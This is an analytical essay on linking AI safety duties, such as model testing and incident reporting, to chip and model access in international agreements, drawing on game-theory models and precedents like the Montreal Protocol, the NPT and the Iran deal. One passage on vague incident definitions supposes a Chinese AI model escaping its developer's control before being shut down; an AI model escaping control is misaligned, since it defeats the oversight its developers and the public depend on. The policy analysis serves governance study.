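Negotiators can put an awkward term in a separate document, either a side letter or a longer side agreement. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico had side agreements on labour and the environment. Such a document can give a treaty's critics something they asked for without changing the main treaty, but its enforcement may be weaker. Lee notes that a government could start the enforcement procedure in NAFTA's environmental agreement only after a person or group had filed a formal complaint. In an AI package, the text would have to make the chip licences depend on the side letter.

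### What does vague wording cost?

Vague wording is often the easiest way to get a signature, since each government can tell its own public what the words mean. The American and Chinese announcements of an incident channel are vague in this way. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident, and Xinhua's list has no definition either. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and the developer shut it down within an hour, Beijing could choose not to tell Washington, on the grounds that nothing reportable had happened. Washington could do the same after an American failure.

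This may be a reasonable start for a channel that two rivals have only just agreed to open. It would be a bad bargain if one side were making concessions in return for the reports. Suppose A and B replace a precise testing duty with a promise to test "where appropriate". B's security ministry drops its objections because it can decide that testing is never appropriate. The duty is now worth perhaps 1 point to A instead of 5, but A still loses 2 points from the access term, which leaves it 1 point worse off overall. Its leaders may sign anyway if they can present the text at home as a success.

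Packages are especially prone to this problem because negotiators who have to settle several subjects have less time to specify each one. Lee suggests that existing international bodies can supply some of the missing detail. For instance, unions could apply a loosely worded trade clause by drawing on years of ILO findings about what violated workers' freedom to organise. AI negotiators have no comparable record of past cases, so they would have to write down the thresholds themselves, such as how much damage makes an incident reportable and how many hours a government has to report it.

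### Can a package create its own supporters?

Besides weakening domestic opposition through drafting, a government can use linkage to bring in new supporters. Christina Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) examines this in American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Farmers who face foreign competition have strong reasons to fight lower trade barriers, and manufacturers have little reason to oppose the farmers if the talks cover only farm products. When the same talks also cover industrial goods, industrial exporters stand to lose their own gains if the farm talks fail, so they have a reason to lobby against the farmers.

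Davis compared negotiations that linked agriculture to other subjects with negotiations that did not, and found that linkage made governments more likely to open their farm markets. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, summarises her result as showing that linkage in global trade organisations sped up the opening of agricultural trade. The institution mattered because exporters had to believe that governments would not settle the industrial terms separately. In Lee's account of Davis's argument, governments can make that commitment credible by negotiating within transparent institutions with elaborate rules.

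Chip makers and cloud companies could play the exporters' role in an AI package. A chip maker that expected new sales in B would have a reason to lobby A's legislature for the whole agreement, including the testing. Companies in B that wanted the chips could press their own security ministry to accept it. But these companies care about the trade, so they would be just as happy with a weak testing duty as a strong one. Once shipments began, they might oppose stopping them over a missed test.

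People who care about the safety duty may not support the package either. The US government has added environmental clauses to its trade agreements since NAFTA, in part to win over environmental groups. On the usual theory, these groups should have welcomed the clauses, because the subject mattered more to Americans than to their trading partners and the clauses had relatively strong enforcement. Lee used groups' letters and public statements, along with reports in a trade journal, to record the positions of 32 groups on ten measures, nearly all trade agreements, between 2002 and 2023. The dataset has 2,336 entries, each for one group's position on one measure in one year.

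Environmental groups with similar goals and similar access to politicians disagreed about the same trade agreements. In May 2007, the Bush administration promised congressional Democrats that future trade deals would recognise seven environmental treaties. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth still did not formally endorse the trade agreement with Peru. The Sierra Club had closer ties to American unions and preferred to seek import duties on companies that profited from illegal logging. The Environmental Investigation Agency knew how CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, worked and regularly attended its meetings, so it was more hopeful about getting the new clauses enforced.

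Lee argues that this is the general pattern. In Lee's account, groups support a linked deal when they can help enforce it, and ties to intergovernmental organisations give them information and allies. After controlling for factors such as a group's revenue and the agreement's enforcement provisions, Lee estimates that a group with no such ties had a 5.7% chance of taking a supportive position, compared with about 7% for a group with five ties, the average number, and 50.5% for a group with 55, the most in the data. The effect is therefore small for a typical group, and the largest estimate applies to a very unusual one. Groups that like working through institutions may also be more likely both to form these ties and to support agreements. Lee's finding that ties reduce outright opposition is weaker still, since it reverses when the Sierra Club is excluded.

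Stronger enforcement provisions were associated with more support, so legal design mattered somewhat. But an AI safety organisation might doubt even a well-drafted testing duty if it could never see the results. The drafting methods therefore conflict, because confidential reports may satisfy B's security ministry but lose the support of safety advocates in A.

Leaders also influence domestic politics by controlling which proposals are considered. Musgrave models a president who can propose a package to Congress and a foreign government, each of which has a veto. Suppose each of two policies can take any value from 0 to 1. On both policies, the foreign government wants 0, Congress wants 1 and the president wants ½. The first policy is currently at ¾ and the second at ¼. Congress would veto lowering the first alone, and the foreign government would veto raising the second alone. But Congress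 and the foreign government would both accept a package that moves the two policies to ½.

They accept because Musgrave measures dissatisfaction as the straight-line distance between an outcome and a player's ideal, and that distance falls from about 0.79 to 0.71 for each of them. If they instead added up their gaps on the two policies, as the four-party table adds up points, each would have a total of 1 before and after and no reason to agree. So the president succeeds in this example only if the other players mind one large disappointment more than two medium ones.

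The Nixon administration used this control both to link issues and to keep them separate. Between 1969 and 1972, it got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking the limits to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. Nixon resisted pressure to link textiles to security for Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although they posed a similar threat to the American textile industry and Washington had similar security leverage over them. Musgrave concludes that an executive's power to refuse linkage may matter more than its power to force it. If a president can license chip exports without asking the legislature, legislators who want safety testing in return may need to write that condition into law.

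Musgrave's theory is about a strong state dealing with weaker allies, and its model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. The theory therefore fits an American deal with a chip-importing ally better than one with China. But domestic politics can stop even a dependent ally from keeping its promises. Putnam cites the same textile dispute as a case of involuntary defection, because Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, could not keep a promise he had made to Nixon.

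## What stops a party taking the benefit and neglecting the duty?

Japan's prime minister could not deliver on his textile promise to Nixon, but a government can also break a promise deliberately because it gains by doing so. In the four-party example, state B gains 4 points from access to chips and models and loses 2 from the safety duty. If its developers quietly stopped testing, B would keep the full 4 points. In a single exchange, it would always do this. But B will want newer chips and models later, so it has to weigh the 2 points it would gain this year against the access it could lose.

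### How patient must the parties be?

Suppose the package runs year after year with no fixed end, and the payoffs in the original table apply each year. B earns 2 points in a year when it complies and 4 in a year when it cheats. At the end of a year of cheating, A finds out with probability *p*. If A finds out, it ends the package for good, and B earns 0 from then on. B values a point next year at *d* points today, where *d*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

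Complying forever is worth

2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*)

Call the value of cheating *V*. B gets 4 this year. With probability 1 − *p* nobody notices, and B is in the same position a year later. So

*V* = 4 + *d*(1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V* = 4/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*))

B complies if 2/(1 − *d*) is at least as large as *V*. Multiplying both sides by the two denominators and dividing by 2 gives

1 − *d* + *dp* ≥ 2 − 2*d*

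and therefore *d*(1 + *p*) ≥ 1, or

*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*)

If A always discovers cheating, B complies when *d* is at least 0.5. If A has a one-in-four chance of discovering it each year, *d* must be at least 0.8. The threshold is the same if B plans to cheat for one year and then comply.

The value of *d* depends on both a government's patience and the chance that the relationship will last. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, multiplies a government's ordinary discount factor by the probability that the relationship will continue. Suppose B's ordinary factor is 0.9, but an election in A gives the package only a 70% chance of surviving each year. Then *d* is 0.63, and A would have to catch cheating at least 59% of the time.

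A can cheat too, by collecting B's test results and incident reports while withholding the chips. It would earn 5 points that year instead of 3, then nothing once B withdrew. If B notices immediately, A will deliver the chips when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 5, so *d* must be at least 0.4. A needs less patience than B because it has more to lose each year. But A could blame a late shipment on a shortage, and if B could recognise a broken promise only a quarter of the time, A's threshold would rise to 0.73.

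These results assume that the injured party can withdraw the whole benefit. If A has already shipped chips that will last for years, B can stop testing and still earn 4 points a year, so it will not comply however patient it is. Suppose A can withdraw only a share *s* of the benefit, perhaps by refusing new chips while the old ones keep running. If cheating is always detected, B complies only when *d* × *s* is at least 0.5. At a *d* of 0.8, A must be able to withdraw at least 62.5% of the benefit.

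This is a reason to deliver benefits in instalments and to provide access that the supplier can revoke, though some AI benefits are easier to take back than others. Frequent checks also help. Suppose A delivers chips quarterly and has a one-in-four chance of catching B each quarter instead of each year. For compliance to be worthwhile, B must then value next quarter at least 0.8 times as much as this one, which is equivalent to valuing next year only 0.41 times as much as this year.

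### Can one subject enforce another?

B may have too little at stake in the chip deal to keep testing, but a great deal at stake in its other dealings with A. In *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo (2001) examined whether governments can use what is at stake in some dealings to protect cooperation in others. In his model, two countries face several repeated prisoner's dilemmas, situations in which both sides gain from cooperating but each does better in the short run by cheating. On some issues, the expected loss from punishment exceeds the gain from cheating, and he calls the difference slack enforcing power.

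Suppose A and B have agreements on tariffs and AI testing. If B cheated on tariffs, it would gain 1 point now and lose 5 to later punishment. If it cheated on testing, it would gain 3 and lose 2. Under separate agreements, B keeps the tariff promise with 4 points to spare and breaks the testing promise. If A threatens to end both agreements over any breach, the punishment is the same whether B breaks one promise or both, so if B cheated at all, it would cheat on both. It would then gain 4 and lose 7, so it keeps both promises.

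The example assumes that the subjects are separable, meaning that what B gets from one does not affect how much it values the other. Linkage deters cheating more when the subjects are substitutes. Imported chips and foreign models rented through the cloud might be an example, since B could cope with losing one but not both. Losing both would then hurt B more than the sum of the two separate losses, and cheating on both together would bring it less than the sum of the two separate gains.

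Two violations are complements if they are worth more together than separately, which makes them harder to police. Hiding chips and skipping tests could be complements, because a developer with a secret data centre can train a model that no tester knows about. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 1999) argued that linkage weakens enforcement in such cases, though Spagnolo's 2001 revision is more favourable to linkage. Putting the two subjects in separate agreements does not remove the temptation, because a government can still cheat on both at once.

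In the revised version, linkage can do harm if three conditions all hold. First, the subjects must be complements with similar amounts of enforcing power, so that there is little to spare on one for use on the other. Second, delegating them to separate national agencies must credibly prevent the government from cheating on both at once. Third, linkage must make that delegation impossible. For example, B might give chip imports to a customs agency and testing to an independent institute, neither of which would help the other break the rules. A linked agreement that put both under one ministry would remove this safeguard.

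Spagnolo finds that cooperation becomes easier still if the agencies can stay independent under a linked agreement. In his model, a law requiring parliament to debate and approve any change to the agencies' mandates is enough to make the delegation credible. The model leaves out the cost of negotiating and running a linked agreement, so it can't show whether the extra enforcement is worth that cost.

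In the invented case, the 4 spare points on tariffs were doing nothing. Suppose the governments were already using all their enforcing power to keep tariffs down and wanted tariffs lower still. Limão asks whether linkage then creates enforcement or only moves it from one subject to another. He models two identical countries that set tariffs and pollution taxes. Each will keep an agreement only if

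gain from cheating once ≤ (*d*/(1 − *d*)) × yearly gain from cooperating

For B with certain detection, both gains are 2 points, so the threshold is again 0.5. In separate agreements, each country must pass this test for tariffs, for pollution taxes and for both together. Under linkage, only the joint test remains, because a government that expects punishment on both issues for cheating on either will cheat on both if it cheats at all. With fewer tests to pass, the countries can always do at least as well in total as they would under separate agreements.

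Linking two policies may still weaken cooperation on one of them. When the policies are independent, as car tariffs and whaling rules would be, linkage in the model only shifts enforcement from one to the other. If tariffs were easier to enforce, the countries end up with higher pollution taxes but also higher tariffs, and people who buy imports pay for both. Limão cites a laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason that found a similar pattern: linking two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

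Linkage can create enforcement power when cheating on one policy makes cheating on the other less attractive. A cheating government wants a high tariff and a low pollution tax, so linkage can help if a higher tariff makes it want a higher pollution tax. In Limão's trade model, this happens only if the pollution crosses borders, the governments care enough about it, and the industries that compete with imports have little political power. Limão calls such policies complements, but they correspond to Spagnolo's substitutes because cheating means raising the tariff and lowering the tax.

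It is hard to tell which case AI testing would fall into. More chips might make B more eager to test models that could harm its own people, but they would also let it gain more from hiding such a model. If the subjects are independent, threatening to stop chip sales over a missed test could increase testing but make the chip trade less open. Buyers who feared a cut-off might also stockpile chips, which would weaken the threat.

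There is some historical evidence that linkage helps governments keep promises. In the 2013 article that supplied the definition of linkage, Poast studied the alliances of buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are or recently were at war. He chose them as a hard case because they are prone to invasion and struggle to hold allies to an agreement. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions saw fewer opportunistic violations than those in other alliances. They also avoided invasion and occupation more often, and third parties attacked them less.

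The trade provisions may not explain the whole effect, since an ally that already valued the buffer state might have been more willing both to trade with it and to defend it. Breaches are also easier to detect in an alliance than in AI safety, because everyone can see whether an army came to help, while a developer can skip a test without anyone outside the company knowing.

### What about states that never sign?

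The threat to end a package has no effect on a free-rider that never joined it. Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate change.

In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), countries act alone, and each sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its own share of world output. Ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of national economies, the average price is about 12% of the efficient one. Voluntary treaties improve on this only slightly. When the countries are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, because in a larger group each country does better by leaving and benefiting from the others' emissions cuts.

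To deter free-riding, William Nordhaus proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not the goods have anything to do with carbon. He simulated it with 15 countries and regions, using 2011 data, four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and tariffs from 0 to 10%. He counted a club as stable if no group of countries could gain by joining or leaving together.

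In his example for the United States, he assumes a carbon price of $25 and a club that already includes the other high-income countries. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | +7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | +35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

Most of the change comes from trade. The United States would gain $36.7 billion from taxing the remaining outsiders' goods if it joined, and would lose $15.6 billion to the members' tariffs if it stayed out.

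Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, all or most regions joined even with a very low tariff, and a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a tariff of about 5% captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, a target price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50, because so many countries preferred to pay the penalty. Across all the combinations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83% of cases, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%.

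If an AI club worked the same way, a modest penalty could be enough to enforce a modest duty such as reporting incidents, but a duty that might keep a country's best model off the market for a year would need a much harsher penalty.

Nordhaus rules out side payments within the club. Such payments can win over a reluctant party, but they can also start a fight over the shares. Suppose three countries share a surplus of 300 equally and any two can form a majority. Two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, which can then tempt one of them away with a better offer. Any division can be overturned in this way.

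The proposal's main weakness is the risk of retaliation. The simulation assumes that outsiders accept the tariffs without imposing any of their own. Because the tariffs would conflict with trade law, Nordhaus proposed amending the law to permit them and forbid retaliation. But the countries facing the tariffs would have little reason to agree. Wolfram and Clausing (2023) also raise trade friction and possible retaliation as concerns about climate clubs, but note that a broad tariff gives outsiders a larger incentive to join.

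No country has tried a club with a uniform tariff, so tests since 2015 have mostly been more models. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best club would include every country except the fossil-fuel producers Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. It would set a carbon price of $110 a ton and need a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods, five times the highest rate Nordhaus tried. Retaliation would matter much more at that rate.

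*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) examines the narrower alternative of taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Even the best-designed border taxes achieved only 3.4% of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would. Nordhaus had also expected little from them, since most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. A narrow tax can still influence a government whose exporters sell a lot to the country charging it. Wolfram and Clausing quote a 2021 news report that Turkey planned to introduce a carbon price to avoid the EU's border charge.

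*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a recent version of this idea, a club whose members commit to net-zero emissions by 2050. The club would impose steep import tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive trade with non-members, plus a uniform tariff surcharge.

In Nordhaus's model of a climate club, a small tariff benefits the country that charges it. He estimates that an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would raise American income by 0.1% and lower China's by 0.018%, if China did not respond. An AI club that withheld chips as its penalty would lack this advantage, because a state that refuses to sell chips gives up revenue, and its chip makers will object. The trade bans in the ozone treaty are a closer precedent for this penalty.

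### The reactors promised to North Korea

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which exchanged a nuclear freeze for energy. North Korea stopped its small reactor at Yongbyon, closed the plant that could extract plutonium from the used fuel, and halted work on two larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. Until the first of these was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

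The drafters divided the exchange into stages so that neither side had to deliver everything first and trust the other to follow. Once much of the reactor project was complete, North Korea had to let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made in the past. It would then receive the key nuclear components, and it would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete.

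The benefit came late. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to build the reactors, and South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost. Members of Congress disliked the deal and restricted money for the oil, which often arrived behind schedule. The builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea could see the delays but could not easily tell whether Washington was stalling or struggling with budgets and contractors.

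North Korea was meanwhile pursuing another route to a bomb. In October 2002, American officials said the North Koreans had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which North Korea then denied. The inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm that the plutonium plants were idle, but they had no access to a hidden enrichment site. The framework dealt with enrichment only indirectly, by referring to an earlier declaration by the two Koreas.

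The consortium stopped delivering oil in December 2002. That month North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It soon restarted the Yongbyon reactor. The consortium abandoned the unfinished reactors in 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

The oil suited a repeated game because it came in instalments and the suppliers could stop it. But the freeze was just as easy to reverse. When the suppliers stopped the oil to punish suspected cheating on uranium, they lost a verified freeze on plutonium that had lasted eight years. An AI supplier could face the same choice if a buyer whose developers submitted most of their models for testing turned out to be hiding one, because ending the whole package would also end the tests that were working.

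### Snapback in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any one party trigger the return of UN sanctions, so that no ally of Iran could block it. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions, and the UN Security Council suspended its own in Resolution 2231. Any party could tell the Council that another was seriously failing to perform. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically, a process known as snapback. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but under snapback a veto could only block the resolution to continue the relief.

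The deal gave Iran no equivalent protection. In May 2018, the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. This was the reverse risk from the four-party example, in which A withholds the benefit. Iran's only real response was to stop complying, which it did in steps from mid-2019. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, most of the Council replied that it could no longer use the deal's procedures because it had left the deal.

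Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the Iran nuclear deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions until 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Security Council's fifteen votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, again with four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

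As the drafters had intended, Iran's allies could not stop the procedure. But the threat of it had not kept Iran within the limits. American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose. Russia and China also declared the restored UN sanctions invalid, and China buys most of Iran's oil exports. The Europeans could therefore withdraw only a small share of the benefit.

Two features of the design weakened the threat. First, it would have expired on 18 October 2025, so Iran could hope to outlast it, and the Europeans had to use it before then. Second, it was all or nothing. The deal recorded Iran's warning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. The penalty was therefore poorly suited to the small early breaches, because it might have ended the whole deal when there was still the most to save.

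### How severe should the penalty be?

A supplier could suspend the benefit for a fixed time and then resume it. In the four-party example, a one-year suspension would never deter B, even with certain detection, because B would save 2 points now and lose 2 later. A two-year suspension deters B if *d* + *d*² is at least 1, which requires a *d* of at least about 0.62. B must therefore be more patient than under a permanent cut-off, which required a *d* of 0.5.

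Better detection allows a shorter suspension. If *d* is 0.9, a two-year suspension is enough when A always catches cheating, but it must last at least six years when A catches cheating only a quarter of the time. Spending on inspectors can therefore let the parties avoid penalties that would wreck the agreement.

Milder penalties also limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and A has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that an honest B has cheated. If A responds by ending the package forever, the value of complying falls from 20 points to 13.8. If A instead suspends access for two years, the value falls only to 18.4, and B still has reason to comply as long as A catches all real cheating. Negotiators could also match the penalty to the breach, withholding a few licences for a late incident report and all new ones for a concealed model.

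A dispute procedure can reduce such mistakes by letting a panel examine the evidence before A acts. But a guilty party keeps receiving the benefit until the panel rules. If the hearing gives B one extra year of access, B complies only when *d* is at least 0.71, even though A detects every breach. A could avoid this by withholding new shipments during the hearing and delivering them if the panel finds in B's favour.

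## What happened when earlier agreements tied duties to trade or supplies?

### The Montreal Protocol

Nordhaus's climate club exists only in simulations, but the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty signed in 1987, has restricted trade with countries that did not join. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best known, which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so a government could hope to keep using them while other countries paid for substitutes.

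The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven governments had ratified it. Together, they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. No group could reach that share without the United States or the European Community.

Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later agreed to stop by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could start ten years later. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. They also stopped importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from non-members. Non-members that showed they already met the limits were exempt, so a country could avoid the bans without signing.

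India and China used too few CFCs to affect the treaty's entry into force, but they could have undone the treaty later by using more. Together they had about two billion people, few of whom owned a refrigerator. If each person had come to use 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, the two countries would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half the 1986 world total.

Neither country signed in 1987. Their governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay poorer ones to switch. Both could also make their own CFCs for a huge domestic market, so the trade bans threatened them less than they threatened export economies. South Korea joined in 1992, before the bans on products took effect. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it adopted the limits to protect its exports.

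In June 1990 the members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. They promised it $160 million over three years, and up to $80 million more if India and China joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The United States had resisted a new fund because it might set a precedent for climate change, but agreed after negotiators added a clause stating that the arrangement did not prejudge how governments would deal with other environmental problems.

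The London amendments made the duty and the benefit depend on each other. They state that developing countries' ability to meet the limits will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that has not received enough can report this, and the other members must consider its case before starting a non-compliance procedure. The Fund pays for large projects in instalments. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories, and released the money year by year as auditors confirmed the cuts.

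The chemical companies mattered too, because they had to make the substitutes. DuPont, an American firm that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, accepted the idea of international limits in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The substitutes cost more, so customers would buy them only once the cheaper product was unavailable, and a treaty would stop DuPont's European competitors from keeping the old market. The companies were less willing to share the new technology. Indian firms that wanted to make one substitute, HFC-134a, said they were asked for about $25 million for a licence.

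The Montreal Protocol has been very successful by the usual measures. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified it, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

The package's contribution is harder to judge. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were essential for getting countries to take part. Members rarely had to use them, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary. The United States probably needed no inducement. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and produce benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly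 by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if the United States were the only country to cut its CFCs. Few governments could produce a similar estimate for testing AI models.

The worst failures involved cheating that nobody reported. In the 1990s smugglers bought CFCs in countries that could still make them legally and sold them in the United States and Europe, where they were scarce. The longer deadlines that had helped win over developing countries therefore also allowed the production that supplied the black market. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which the treaty's own reporting had missed. The gas was detectable from hundreds of kilometres away, and a second team traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. China had already taken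 the Fund's money to close its factories. The Chinese authorities inspected and prosecuted producers, and emissions soon fell.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, promises civil nuclear technology to states that renounce nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested a weapon by 1967 could keep theirs but had to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties agreed not to acquire any and to let IAEA inspectors check all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

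The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states to take effect. But it could not serve its purpose without the countries that could build a bomb but had not, such as West Germany and Japan. Both had growing nuclear industries and worried that inspectors would slow down their plants and learn their commercial secrets, while American competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open America's civil plants to the same checks. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

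The inspections, known as safeguards, resemble an audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anything moves between visits. They try to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Its 35-member board can only refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

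For the first two decades of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state's access to nuclear technology hardly depended on accepting inspections of all its nuclear facilities. Article III obliged exporters to put safeguards on the items they sold, but not to require inspections of the buyer's other facilities. A state that refused to sign could therefore buy a reactor, let inspectors monitor it, and run a secret one elsewhere. It got much of the technology that members got and kept the option of building a bomb.

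India exposed a gap in the conditions attached to nuclear supplies when it exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India described the explosion as peaceful. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export guidelines in 1978. Most suppliers still required safeguards only on what they sold. In 1992 the group agreed to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities, before selling reactors or fuel to any state other than the five recognised nuclear powers.

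In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its 1992 export rules for India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and its nuclear companies wanted customers. India offered to separate its civil plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and continue its moratorium on testing. The group decides by consensus, so Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could each have blocked the exception, but they gave way under heavy American pressure.

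The exception gave inspectors access to reactors they could not previously visit, but India gained more. Its reactors had been running at about half their capacity for lack of uranium, and imports helped to raise this to about 80% within a few years. Critics objected that importing fuel for power stations would leave more of India's own uranium for weapons. The exception also showed other governments that a sufficiently important country could refuse the duty and eventually get the benefit. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China sold it more reactors, which it defended as part of an older contract. American companies gained little from the deal for years, mainly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims for damages after an accident.

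#### Did the benefit help weapons programmes?

Chips and models could make a buyer more dangerous, and nuclear exports raised the same concern. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that states that received civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. He argued that reactors and training give a country the engineers and materials that make a bomb cheaper to build. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar pattern in the IAEA's own aid programme, where states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

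In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig traced the danger more narrowly to sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs or plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. A power programme gives a state some of the necessary skills, but it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence services and makes the state depend on suppliers who could cut it off.

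These studies disagree partly because they define "help" and "weapons programme" differently. Who receives reactors may also depend on who wants a bomb, because a state that wants one may ask for more reactors, or suppliers may avoid it. If Miller is right, an AI supplier might gain some control over a buyer by making it dependent on imported chips, though the comparison is limited because chips, unlike reactors, don't need refuelling.

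Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen to twenty-five by the 1970s. The NPT has had near-universal membership for decades, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. However, many members never wanted a bomb, and others had American or Soviet security guarantees. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for the fact that states that don't want weapons are more likely to join, and still found that membership made proliferation less likely. Their adjustment relies on what researchers can observe about a government's intentions, which governments try to hide.

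Inspectors also missed two of the best-known violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered that Iraq, then a member in good standing, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites. In response, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but states may decline it. Wasil and colleagues recount that an opposition group revealed Iran's secret facilities in 2002, and that the agency inspected them and found a breach only afterwards. Several proposals for an international AI body nevertheless use the IAEA as a model, including one in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

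### Cambodia's garment quotas

The United States and Cambodia signed a much smaller package in January 1999, and compliance with it was far better documented. Cambodia's clothing exports were growing quickly, and because the country had not yet joined the WTO, the United States could negotiate limits on them directly. American unions wanted limits and better treatment of Cambodian workers, while Cambodia's government and factory owners wanted as much access to the American market as they could get.

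The agreement between the United States and Cambodia set quotas on a dozen categories of clothing and let them grow by 6% a year. The United States would add up to 14% more each year if it found that factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. When the two governments extended the agreement to the end of 2004, they raised the maximum bonus to 18%. This design was more flexible than the all-or-nothing penalties in the Iran deal because the United States could reward partial progress.

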